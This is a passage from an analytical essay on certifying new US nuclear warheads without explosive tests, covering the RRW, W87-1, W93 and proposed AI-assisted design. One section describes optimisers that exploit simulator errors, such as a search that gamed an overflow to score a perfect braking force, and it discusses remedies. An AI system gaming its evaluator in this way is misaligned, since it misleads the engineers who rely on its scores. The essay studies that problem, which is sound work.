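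The certification plan that the National Academies committee saw included six key experiments and about six to ten smaller hydrodynamic tests. The committee called this "minimal" and noted that the schedule assumed success and made too little provision for explaining an unexpected result.

NNSA read JASON's report quite differently. In *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007), published on 28 September, the agency said JASON had concluded that NNSA's approach, with "additional technical, experimental and peer review enhancements", could show that the warhead was certifiable without a test. Lewis joked that the Hindenburg airship would also have been fine with the same kind of enhancements.

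The two readings are compatible on the facts. JASON did not find that the warhead would fail or that certification was impossible, and NNSA admitted that it had more work to do. But NNSA left the words "not yet assured" out of its announcement, and the title sounds much more positive than JASON's summary. Lewis drew a harsher conclusion than the summary requires, suggesting that NNSA's plan might have produced a warhead that nobody could certify without a test.

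The Federation of American Scientists asked how much confidence would be enough, a question neither side had answered. It guessed that the reviewers would each have had high confidence that WR1 would work. But if "high" meant 90 per cent, while existing warheads deserved 98 or 99 per cent, replacing them would make a failure five to ten times as likely. Nobody can measure these percentages, but they illustrate why a replacement that would probably work isn't good enough.

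### Advanced Certification and the end of the money

Congress had increased the programme's funding to $35.8 million by 2007. NNSA asked for $88.8 million for 2008 and received nothing, although the Navy got $15 million for its share of the work.

Congress told NNSA to begin a research program called Advanced Certification because it believed JASON had revealed "significant systemic gaps" in how the laboratories certified weapons. The program was to expand independent review, improve the codes, explore ways a warhead might fail, assess manufacturing processes and study the new safety and security mechanisms. The National Academies thought this work should cover life extensions and annual assessments as well as the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW). If the laboratories lacked a good way to connect a new warhead to old tests, they might also misjudge old warheads that had changed.

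Lewis proposed going further. Instead of building WR1, the laboratories could do most of the valuable research on certification, security and manufacturing as part of maintaining existing warheads. They would turn to a completely new design only as a last resort, if they lost confidence in an essential warhead and could certify its replacement without a test.

NNSA asked for $10 million for 2009, partly to resolve the questions about certification, and Congress refused that too. Barack Obama had said as a candidate that he would "not authorize the development of new nuclear weapons", and his administration cancelled the programme in its 2010 budget.

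Some of the objections to the RRW were technical:

- The laboratories had not shown that they could certify WR1.
- They did not sufficiently understand its security features, or how cheaper manufacturing would affect its performance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON recommended keeping the old manufacturing processes as a hedge, which would have cancelled some of the promised savings.
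- The main reason for replacing warheads had become weaker after scientists estimated in 2006 that most pits would last for more than a century.

Other objections were political. Pete Visclosky, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the budget, complained that there was no new strategy behind the warhead and no plan for how many the country needed. The AAAS panel noted that neither the President nor a cabinet member had made a clear case for it, though the plan would need support from a dozen successive Congresses. Critics also worried about how other countries would react to a new American weapon. NNSA insisted that WR1 would have the same military capabilities as the W76, but Lewis argued that it would be considerably better at destroying missile silos, so other governments had grounds for suspicion.

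The programme ended for political reasons before it was settled whether WR1 could be certified without a test, so WR1 counts as neither a success nor a failure of certification. Experts who had studied the design still wanted years of further work before trusting it, even though it was conservative, had generous margins and was derived from a tested one.

JASON also weakened NNSA's general case for replacement in 2009, when it reported that accumulated changes had not increased the risk to certification of existing warheads. Kristensen and Oelrich (2009), in *JASON and Replacement Warheads*, called this an "unambiguous rejection" of the claim that the arsenal needed new warheads to stay reliable. That slightly overstates the finding, because JASON had shown that replacement was unnecessary for certification at that time but had not shown that it would bring no benefit.

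Records that NNSA released to Hafemeister suggest another problem with the case for replacement. Among the types still in the stockpile, six defects in the nuclear stages had required a retrofit or a major redesign. All six were design flaws, and they were discovered on average 1.8 years after the first warhead of the type left the factory. In the retired types, design flaws had caused 33 such repairs and ageing only five. For some years, a new warhead could therefore be more likely to fail than the old one it replaced, whose design flaws had mostly been found. Inspectors and analysts found five of the six flaws without a nuclear test, the exception being the W80's failure in the cold. That is reassuring, but all these designs had already gone through nuclear tests during development, so the list includes only flaws that remained after those tests.

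### Warheads for two services

The Obama administration next considered a plan called "3+2", under which the country would eventually have three types of missile warhead and two types of weapon for aircraft. Each missile warhead would use the same nuclear parts on both the Air Force's land-based missiles and the Navy's submarine missiles. Officials called these warheads interoperable.

NNSA asked JASON whether a hidden fault in a shared part could disable too much of the arsenal. JASON's *Technical Considerations for the Evolving U.S. Nuclear-Weapons Stockpile* (2015) concluded that deploying a second type of warhead helps protect against an undiscovered flaw, even if the second type is less reliable. But this doesn't help if the flaw is in something both types share.

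Sharing parts between warhead types can make it much more likely that both fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose one type has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that disables every copy, and a second type has a 10 per cent chance. If the flaws are independent, the chance that neither type works is 0.5 per cent. If instead 3 percentage points of each risk come from the same shared part, that chance rises to about 3 per cent, even though each type is as reliable as before.

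JASON also warned that making one set of nuclear parts suit two missiles could force designers to accept a smaller margin in the primary. The RRW's designers, by contrast, had been free to add weight and had used that freedom to increase the margin.

For the second of the shared warheads, designers were considering surrounding existing pits with an explosive much harder to set off by accident than the one those pits were designed for. The pits' good test record applied only partly to this design, because the laboratories had far less test experience with such combinations than with the usual pairings. JASON thought the performance of such a primary might be more uncertain than that of any primary in the stockpile. It found the early work encouraging but thought it was too early to say whether the primary could be certified.

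In its 2015 budget, the administration postponed the first shared warhead by about five years. By 2026, NNSA was developing separate warheads for land- and sea-based missiles.

### The W87-1 and the W93

The W87-1 is the warhead for Sentinel, the Air Force's planned land-based missile. NNSA treats it as a modification of the W87, which entered production in 1986, and numbers its work accordingly. Changes to an existing weapon go through phases 6.1 to 6.6, while a new weapon starts at Phase 1. The Department of Energy lists the W87-1 in Phase 6.3 and plans to start Phase 3 for the W93 in the 2027 budget year, although both phases consist of development engineering.

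NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), told a House committee in April that the first finished W87-1 was on track for the early 2030s. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reports that the agency wanted $913 million for the warhead in 2027, up from $649 million the year before. A 2023 estimate put the whole programme at $15.9 billion, and budget documents suggest that NNSA has since revised this. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets* describes major delays and rising costs for the missile meant to carry the warhead.

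The W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, is further from the existing stockpile. Work on it began in 2020. According to Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026), the W93 and its re-entry body, the Mk7, are the first such American programme in nearly four decades. Britain will also use the Mk7.

Los Alamos, which lost the RRW competition with an untested design, is responsible for the W93's nuclear package and is staying closer to past tests this time. Spivey (2025) writes in *Full ahead for the W93*, an article in the laboratory's magazine, that the design "leverages previously tested nuclear components", updated with modern manufacturing and advanced materials. The article does not identify the components or say whether they were ever tested together, so the W93 could be anything from a slight variation on a tested warhead to a new combination of components.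 The new materials and manufacturing methods also raise some of the questions that JASON asked about WR1.

NNSA requested $1.1 billion for the W93 in 2027, up from $807 million the year before. It expects production to start in the mid-2030s. The Navy announced on 24 September 2026 that its part of the programme had entered engineering and manufacturing development. Vice Admiral Douglas Williams, who directs the Navy office in charge, described the pace as "hyper-speed".

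If the laboratories certify the W93 without a test, that will be the most important American precedent so far for certifying a new warhead this way. It will still be weak evidence that simulation can predict how an unfamiliar design will perform, because the W93's designers deliberately chose familiar parts.

### The designs in the 2027 budget

Congress and NNSA now want new weapons faster. The defence authorisation act for 2026 created a rapid capabilities programme within NNSA, and the agency asked for $499 million for it in 2027, up from $305 million for the offices the programme replaced. The budget documents describe three possible new weapons in much less detail than is available on the W93.

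The first is the Nuclear Deterrent System-Air-delivered, a bomb for destroying deeply buried targets. TWZ's *New Nuclear Bunker Buster Bomb Plans Revealed* quotes a request for $99.8 million in funding for future programmes, which would start work on this bomb and on production assessments for two rapid capability projects.

In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft bill with $77.1 million for a "B94", the first new designation for an American nuclear bomb in decades. In *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, Trevithick (2026) thinks the B94 is probably the same weapon, but nobody has confirmed this. An NNSA spokesperson said more information would come out "when it is strategically beneficial to the United States".

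The second possible weapon is the WXX, a concept NNSA is assessing and earlier described as part of its work on future re-entry systems. The third is a future strategic warhead for the Navy, which is still in an early study. The government has not publicly identified a tested design that any of the three is based on, so outsiders cannot place them on the scale.

The bomb may be the easiest to keep close to tested designs. In a 2008 report on reusing pits, NNSA told Congress that bombs offer designers the most opportunities for improvement because aircraft can carry more weight and volume than missiles. The National Academies made a similar point about the B83, a heavy bomb with a larger ratio of margin to uncertainty than any American missile warhead. They thought the laboratories could certify a weapon that differed from it only insignificantly. A bomb for buried targets must also survive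 hitting the ground at speed, which engineers can check by dropping inert ones.

### What closeness rules out

All these programmes have followed much the same strategy, in which the laboratories gain confidence in a warhead largely by limiting how new it is. NNSA preferred Livermore's design, which had a tested ancestor, to the more original one. The AAAS panel put test history ahead of new features, and Los Alamos is building the W93 from components that have a test history.

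Staying close to tested designs makes sense for a government that mainly wants to replace ageing weapons, but it seriously restricts one that wants a weapon to do something no tested design can do. Old tests remain relevant when the changes are small, though so are the benefits. A design based on a different principle might bring a large benefit, but designers would have to defend it almost entirely with codes and partial experiments.

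The Federation of American Scientists suggested choosing a warhead that the country could certify with the methods it already had. Its answer was a simple uranium bomb like the one used at Hiroshima. The military would never need to test such a bomb, though it would be big, clumsy and suitable only for slow aircraft. About a dozen, stored in deep tunnels, would be enough if the arsenal's only purpose were to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

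Hardly anyone in the American government wants that arsenal, but the proposal shows that the need for tests depends on military requirements as well as on the quality of simulation. Certifying the RRW without a test was plausible because the Pentagon was willing to accept a heavier warhead. If the Pentagon later wants a lighter or more unusual one, certification without a test could become implausible again.

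### Whether new designs create pressure to test

NNSA has argued since the RRW that new warheads can reduce the need for tests, and its current official position is that it needs none. In August 2024 its head said that the United States had "no technical reasons" to conduct them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The W87-1 and W93 were already in development, so the statement is some reassurance about those two, but it is much less informative about designs that were then barely more than ideas.

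Arms control analysts tend to expect the opposite. They think an untested warhead would give officials a reason to doubt the arsenal that they would not have if they kept the old warheads. Hafemeister pointed out in 2007 that although Congress and the administration had agreed to field the RRW without a test, a later government could reverse that decision.

People who want to resume testing have different reasons. Some distrust both old and new warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* (2007) describes the view that only nuclear testing can maintain confidence in the stockpile. Others care less about reliability. Press reports in 2020 said some supporters thought a test might help in negotiations with Russia and China. A former Trump administration official later called for "immediate test readiness" to give the President more ways to respond to rivals. A technical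 assurance from the laboratories would not persuade people who want a test for its political effect.

The budget request for the rapid capabilities programme includes "accelerated testing", but nothing in the request indicates that this means nuclear explosions. Readers who have followed the dispute over President Trump's order could easily misread the term. Lewis and Stein (2025) observe in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons all the time in many other ways.

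The pressure is likely to be strongest when a programme is close to completion and its margins are doubtful. The government could then relax the requirements, delay the warhead, cancel it or test it. In 2009 cancellation was easy because the old warheads were in good condition. The Navy will probably have the same option with the W93 if it keeps the W76 and W88 in service until the new warhead is proven. The choice would be harder if the President had been told the weapon was urgent and no existing warhead could replace it. Faster schedules add to the problem by leaving less time for the extra experiments that JASON repeatedly requested.

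A test would also have harmful effects outside the programme. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, has said that neither science nor military necessity justifies a test. These are strong reasons against testing to settle a doubt about one warhead, especially if an older warhead can do the same job.

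Members of Congress raised testing policy at hearings on NNSA's budget in April and May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). On present schedules, the W87-1 will be the first new warhead to need certification, probably around the end of the decade or soon after. It is also the most similar to one the United States has tested, so certifying it without a test would be only weak evidence that the laboratories could certify the other new warheads that way.

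## What AI design tools have done, and how a search exploits errors in a simulator

The W93's designers are staying close to past tests by choosing parts with a test history. AI tools could lead designers away from those tests, because the tools can compare far more designs than people can, and the design with the best score may be unlike anything tested. The weapons laboratories already use such tools, but the government has not announced an AI-designed warhead.

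### Commercial models on a classified computer

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up a machine learning project called Vidya in 2019, partly to improve methods that must learn from little data and to support decisions about the stockpile. The laboratories began using commercial AI models on classified weapons work more recently. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to install its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that all three weapons laboratories share.

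By August, Venado was on a classified network and running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed studies of plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats among its future uses. NNSA's acting head said the agency was using its computers with AI to analyse measurements and plan better experiments. None of these uses requires asking an AI system to design a weapon.

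The stated aims soon became broader. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which launched an Energy Department programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI tools. The department set 26 challenges for the programme, and Scoles (2026), in *Trump’s Genesis Mission is putting AI to work on nuclear weapons*, counts seven that concern nuclear weapons and national security. Several are defensive, such as tracing the origin of radioactive material. Another is titled "Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes" in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* list.

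Scoles also reports that AI will search the department's archive of old weapons tests and classified experiments. This could be useful because few designers with test experience remain and they may have forgotten relevant results, but a search can't add new tests to the archive.

NNSA's administrator is more explicit about warheads. In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) writes that the laboratories will use Genesis to "improve warhead designs", discover materials and speed up production. He also wants new weapons beyond those already planned, and argues that being able to field "bespoke nuclear weapons" quickly would discourage rivals from introducing new ones. These are still plans, and they would be hard to combine with the laboratories' cautious approach to certification.

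Williams stresses that AI supports human experts without replacing them, and that only the President can decide to use a nuclear weapon. Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar, told Scoles that "AI is just another way of doing computers". That fairly describes how the laboratories have used AI so far, but errors in evaluating designs become more dangerous when the computer can also propose them.

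### Aires Tide

The laboratories' main public demonstration of AI design is Aires Tide, which NNSA (2026) announced on 24 June. It is a cone-shaped flight test vehicle with instruments that measure the heat and vibration a weapon would experience on the way to its target. It is not a warhead and has no nuclear stages, so designing it did not require predicting nuclear performance.

The engineers connected an AI model to their simulation programs. Sandia's project leader, Daniel Turner, told SIGNAL Media for *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that an engineer might ask for a structure that would hold the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat. The AI system would then run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Previously, engineers had to set up and evaluate each case themselves.

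According to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026), the team used AI to design the test vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put the sensors and power equipment. People set the goals, printed the metal body, assembled the vehicles and ran the tests. The full-size vehicle is 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall, and its printed structure took less than six days to make.

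NNSA says this approach was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. Sandia says the work took five months instead of the usual two years or so, which is closer to five times faster. NNSA may be comparing only part of the process, but it does not explain the figure or give the costs in its announcement. It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI, because 3D printing alone can save a lot of time and money.

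The team tested smaller versions in Sandia's wind tunnels. In May 2026 it dropped two of them from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over an Army range in Utah. The vehicles carried flight controls to keep them stable and sensors to record shock and vibration. The team recovered one, and NNSA called both flights successful.

The drops were too slow to test whether the AI's solutions to heating would work during re-entry. Even without air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres per second, while a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at several kilometres per second. The announcements also do not compare the measurements with the simulations' predictions.

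Aires Tide is good evidence that AI can shorten the work between an idea and a flying prototype. Its engineers still flew it, and they plan to use the results to improve later designs, so it doesn't show that engineers can skip flight tests.

### The optimizer's curse

Faster simulation lets designers consider more designs. NTSA, a simulation industry association, quotes Erica Briscoe, who manages research on AI design at the Pentagon's advanced research agency, as saying that AI could "explore wider design spaces than a human team could possibly do". A wider search is more likely to include an excellent design, but also a mediocre one that the simulator scores far too highly.

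Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are correct on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, and usually both contribute.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true merits of 1,000 possible designs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A simulator gives each design a score equal to its true merit plus a random error, and the errors have the same average and standard deviation as the merits.

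The scores vary more than the merits because they include the errors. Their standard deviation is

√(1² + 1²) = 1.41

The highest of 1,000 values from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Merit and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average they also contribute equally to the winner's score, about 2.3 each.

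If the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the winning design scores about 3.3 and has a true value of about 3.2. So a more accurate simulator gives a lower winning score but a better design.

| Standard deviation of errors | Designs searched | Winner's average score | Winner's average merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
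| 1 | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Searching a thousand times as many designs with the poor simulator raises the winner's merit by 1.1, but it raises the overestimate by the same amount. The search is still useful, because a design worth 2.3 is far better than an average one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the curse doesn't mean the optimizer is making bad decisions.

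The overestimate matters more for a weapon that nobody will test, because officials have to judge whether it will work at all. Suppose a design needs a merit of at least 3 to work. A winning design that scores 4.6 in the simulator appears to have a comfortable margin, but if the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1, it has only about a one in six chance of working.

Even in a search of three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* reports about two standard deviations for 30 options. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, because that option can be chosen without a favorable error.

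### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that errors are independent across designs, have the same typical size, and are unrelated to a design's merit. Real simulators differ from these assumptions in several ways, some of which make the problem smaller.

A simulator's errors are usually similar for similar designs. If it overrated every design by the same amount, a search would still find the best one, although its predicted performance would be too high by that amount. Comparing a thousand variations on one tested device may therefore be less risky than comparing a thousand unrelated designs.

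But errors are usually larger for unfamiliar designs. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 designs are close to tested ones and have errors of 0.2, while the other 500 are unfamiliar and have errors of 1. Both groups are equally good on average. The best-scoring familiar design scores about 3.1 and has a true value of 3.0. The best-scoring unfamiliar design scores about 4.3 but has a true value of only 2.1. A search that ranks designs only by score will usually choose the unfamiliar one, even though it is worse. The search moves away from tested designs, even if nobody intended that, because the simulator's errors are largest far from them.

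Some simulator errors are rare and large instead of following a bell curve. Suppose a simulator is accurate to 0.2 for most designs, but one design in a thousand triggers a fault that adds 10 to its score. Engineers who try ten designs have only a 1 per cent chance of triggering the fault, and the true merit of their best-scoring design is about 1.5. A search of 1,000 designs has a 63 per cent chance of triggering it. When that happens, the search picks a faulty design, whose true merit is on average only about 0.3. In this example, the larger search usually gives a worse result.

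Most optimisation programs change a design slightly, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat, rather than picking designs at random. If a change improves the score only because of an error in the simulator, the program keeps it just as it would keep a real improvement. Over many steps, this can lead to designs that the simulator gets badly wrong.

### Designs that people went on to build

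*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which a search exploited errors in a simulator. In one, the software engineer Robert Feldt used an automated search to minimize the force needed to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search produced a solution with a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero. The solution got a perfect score, but it would have subjected a real aircraft to an enormous force.

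An engineer who looked at that solution would probably notice the mistake. Errors are harder to spot when the design looks reasonable. In *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) let a program evolve simple crawling robots in simulation, then built three of them and measured how far they moved. The distances for the built robots allow for their smaller size:

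| Robot | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance when built (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

The robot that did worst in the simulation did best in reality. The other two fell short because their limbs slipped on the floor more than the simulator predicted. Three robots are too few to establish a rule, but the optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, in which the highest scores had the largest errors.

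Other optimised designs have worked well. NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites, launched in March 2006, carried an antenna that a program had evolved in simulation. It looked like a bent paper clip, a shape an engineer would have been unlikely to draw. The unusual shape posed little risk because the equations for radio waves are well known and a simulator can solve them accurately for a few pieces of bent wire. The engineers could also build prototypes and measure them on the ground before launch.

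A more recent success depended on correcting the simulator. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI system called Swift to fly a racing drone, mostly in simulation. They also flew the real drone, measured how its movements and sensors differed from the simulation, and added those differences to the simulator before training Swift further. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. Swift learned to control a machine rather than design one, but its training was also a search that could have exploited errors in the simulated flight.

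Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has seen encouraging results with fusion targets. Its *Breaking the ICE* reports that an optimiser that changed all the parameters at once arrived at two changes people had already made in real campaigns.

These cases are too varied to give a failure rate for designs that come from simulation. People also tend to publish successes and striking failures more than ordinary disappointments. In the successes, the simulator was accurate for the features that mattered, either because the physics was simple or because engineers had corrected the simulator with measurements. A warhead's physics is complex, and the measurements of its nuclear stages come from old designs.

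### Penalising uncertainty

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to reduce each estimate according to how uncertain it is, before choosing. In the example the best estimate of a design's merit is

score × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true merits and *e* that of the errors. If both are 1, the designer should halve every score, which turns the winner's 4.6 into the correct 2.3. If *e* is 0.2, the designer should divide the score by only 1.04.

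When all the designs have the same uncertainty, this corrects the estimate without changing which design ranks first. It changes the choice when some designs are more uncertain than others. In the example with two groups, it lowers the estimate for the top unfamiliar design from 4.3 to about 2.1 and for the top familiar design from 3.1 to 3.0, so the designer picks the familiar one, which is better.

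Companies that run many online experiments face the same problem, because they launch the changes that appeared to work best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the estimated effects of the chosen changes are often too high, and proposes a correction of this general type. These companies have many past results that they can use to estimate the usual size of their errors.

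Designers of warheads have far fewer, and the correction is only as good as their estimate of *e*. If they believe the errors are 0.2 when they are really 1, they will reduce the score of 4.6 to 4.4, when the design is worth 2.3. A search program that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty will also tend to find designs for which the penalty is too small. Raising the penalty for all unfamiliar designs gives some protection, but it also makes designers reject good ones.

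### Staying where the simulator has been right

A simpler rule is to limit the search to conditions in which measurements have confirmed the simulator. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 designs meet this rule, and the simulator's error for them is 0.2. The best-scoring one will be worth about 2.5. That is slightly better than the 2.3 from searching all 1,000 with errors of 1, and the designers will be able to predict its worth much more accurately.

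However, they give up the best of the other 900 designs. With a perfect simulator, the best of all 1,000 would score about 3.2. If the government wanted AI to find something that human designers had missed, this rule may exclude it.

The rule is also difficult to apply, because the laboratories have no agreed measure of how close a design is to tested ones. Human designers can apply a vague rule with judgement, but an optimiser needs a precise limit and will often push designs up to it. If the limit is slightly too generous somewhere, the search is likely to find that spot.

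### Checking with another code

Designers can also run the winning design through a second code that the search did not use. If the second code's errors are independent of the first's, they are no more likely to favor the winning design than any other. In the example with errors of 1, the first code gives the winner 4.6, while the second gives it 2.3 on average, which is correct. Such a large difference is a sign that the search may have exploited the first code's errors.

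The check is weaker if the codes share part of their error. If the shared part accounts for half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each code's errors, the second code will give the winner about 3.4 on average. That looks like a sensible downward correction, but it is still 1.1 too high. Los Alamos and Livermore have separate codes but calibrated them on the same nuclear tests.

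Protein design provides a measured example of one AI system checking another's designs. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De Novo Design of Protein Structure and Function with RFdiffusion*, used one system to design proteins that should stick to chosen targets and another, AlphaFold2, to select the promising ones. Both had learned from much the same collection of known protein structures. About 19 per cent of the selected proteins worked when the team made them. That was far better than earlier methods had managed and very useful to a laboratory that can make a hundred proteins and keep the best, but it would be a poor success rate for someone who had to rely on one protein without testing it.

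A second code is also no longer an independent check if designers use it repeatedly. If they reject every winning design that it scores badly and search again, they are in effect searching both codes, and will eventually find a design that both score too highly. They need to keep at least one check out of the search until the end, and accept the result.

Independent checking can catch simulation errors even without a second code. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their paper on the optimizer's curse after Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed out an error in the simulation behind one of its figures. When the true values of the options were one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, but the correct number was 0.54. The general argument still held, but the paper had understated the size of the effect.

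### Choosing what to test

The most reliable remedy is to build some of the designs and measure them. Because experiments are expensive, designers should choose those most likely to change their decision, which are not always experiments on the design that currently looks best.

Suppose a designer has two candidates left after allowing for the optimizer's curse. Design A has an expected value of 3.0, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and design B has an expected value of 2.8, with an uncertainty of 1. Without an experiment, the designer picks A. A perfect test of A would raise the expected value of the final choice only to about 3.02, because A will probably still look better afterwards. A perfect test of B would raise it to about 3.3, because B may turn out to be much better than A, and if it doesn't, the designer can still choose A.

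An experiment can also help with many designs at once by correcting the simulator. Sandia did this for the non-nuclear parts of the W93 with Atrax, a flight on a sounding rocket, which carries instruments to high altitude without going into orbit. The flight measured the vibration of re-entry. A Sandia engineer told Sandia Lab News that getting confidence in the simulation tools earlier "allows more time to inform the design of components". According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, the test removed uncertainties about the aerodynamic forces that cause the vibration.

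After such an experiment, designers should correct the simulator, search again and test the new best design, because the corrected simulator may have a different error that the search can exploit. Swift's developers could do this with short flights of a small drone, and Sandia can do it with rockets and balloons. For a warhead's nuclear stages, the laboratories can repeat the cycle only with partial experiments. An optimiser could still exploit errors that make a design look better than it is in the parts of the code that those experiments don't test, mainly those that model the growth of the chain reaction and the operation of the secondary.

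## Whether a superhuman design could be fielded without a test

An optimiser exploits a simulator's errors because the simulator is its only measure of a design. A superhuman AI system, one better at the relevant engineering than any human team, might recognise many of those errors and allow for others. Some writers on AI expect such a system to develop new technology with very few experiments. Others think it would have to wait for experimental results much as people do. The history of warheads supports parts of both views.

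### What old data could still reveal

The best-known argument that few experiments are needed comes from a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagines a civilisation full of Einsteins that receives a coded message from another universe. Every ten years a grid of about four million binary digits arrives. Physicists work out much of the senders' physics from the first three grids, and by the fifth they can predict roughly what will arrive. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations.

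He accepts that a single binary digit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and that it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thinks these limits are far beyond what people have ever extracted from data.

The warhead record partly supports him. Designers had the test results that exposed the "missing energy" for decades before Hurricane's team explained them, and a better reasoner might have found the explanation sooner. But the team still needed new experiments to check its answer. Even in the story, two theories fit the first grid, and the physicists can choose between them only when the second grid arrives.

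A better reasoner could learn more from old tests if rival theories make very different predictions for them. Suppose two theories differ in their predictions for a new warhead, but their predictions for old tests differ by only 1 per cent. If each measurement has an independent error of 5 per cent, the average of 100 tests has an error of 0.5 per cent, which is small enough to favour one theory. An AI system might find that pattern where people had missed it. If the predictions for old tests differ by only 0.1 per cent, the same confidence requires 10,000 tests, and the United States conducted 1,054. The AI system might still use other evidence to choose the correct theory, but the old yields would not be enough.

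*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a page of answers to common questions about AI safety, adds that confirming a theory often takes little more evidence than thinking of it. Its example is general relativity, which explained existing physics before anyone set out to confirm it by experiment. But the lithium explanation of Castle Bravo also seemed to fit the known facts, and it was wrong.

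### Designing around what nobody knows

A superhuman designer could also choose a design that works whichever theory is correct. In this invented example, a weapon needs a performance of at least 5, and three theories about its physics are equally likely:

| Design | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Design A has the higher average but a one in three chance of failing. Design B works in every case, so the designer doesn't need to know which theory is right. The Hiroshima bomb and the thicker capsule at NIF were both robust in roughly this way. Human designers usually accept more weight or lower efficiency to make a design robust, and a better designer might find a robust design that compromises less on either.

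This seems the best argument for fielding a superhuman design without a nuclear test, because the designer does not have to predict the exact yield. But the argument fails if the list omits the correct theory, as it did when the W80 failed in the cold. A superhuman designer would probably consider more possibilities than the W80's designers did, but it could not be sure it had considered them all.

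It could also make better use of the experiments that policy permits. Suppose two theories predict 50 and 51 for the result of one experiment, and 50 and 60 for another, and each measurement has a standard error of 2. Scientists would have to run the first experiment 36 times to separate the theories by three standard errors, while a single run of the second would separate them by five. At NNSA's goal of three subcritical experiments a year, 36 runs would take 12 years, so choosing the right experiment could save more than a decade.

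The designer could go further and prefer warheads whose least certain steps people can measure in a laboratory. This would help with the implosion and the materials, but it would help much less to decide between theories that differ only once the chain reaction starts to grow.

### What more intelligence cannot replace

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects very capable AI to speed up science greatly but not instantly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, inherently unpredictable systems, human rules and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

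Most of these limits apply to warheads. Between the end of 2012 and May 2024, subcritical experiments took place only about once every twenty months. Scorpius will not be finished until the 2030s, and policy rules out the most informative experiment. Unpredictability is less of a problem, because a warhead with generous margins is not sensitive to tiny disturbances the way the weather is. Designers usually predicted the yield of such a device correctly on its first test.

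Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some limits over time, for example by inventing instruments that collect the missing data. He also sees advanced AI as a scientist that plans and directs experiments, and objects to treating it as only a tool for analysing results. One of his examples also supports Yudkowsky. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But once someone had the idea, biologists could check it in an ordinary laboratory.

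Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that a shortage of data would slow AI progress in general but not stop it. That conclusion is less encouraging for warheads, because no permitted experiment can supply the missing data on how the nuclear stages perform at full yield.

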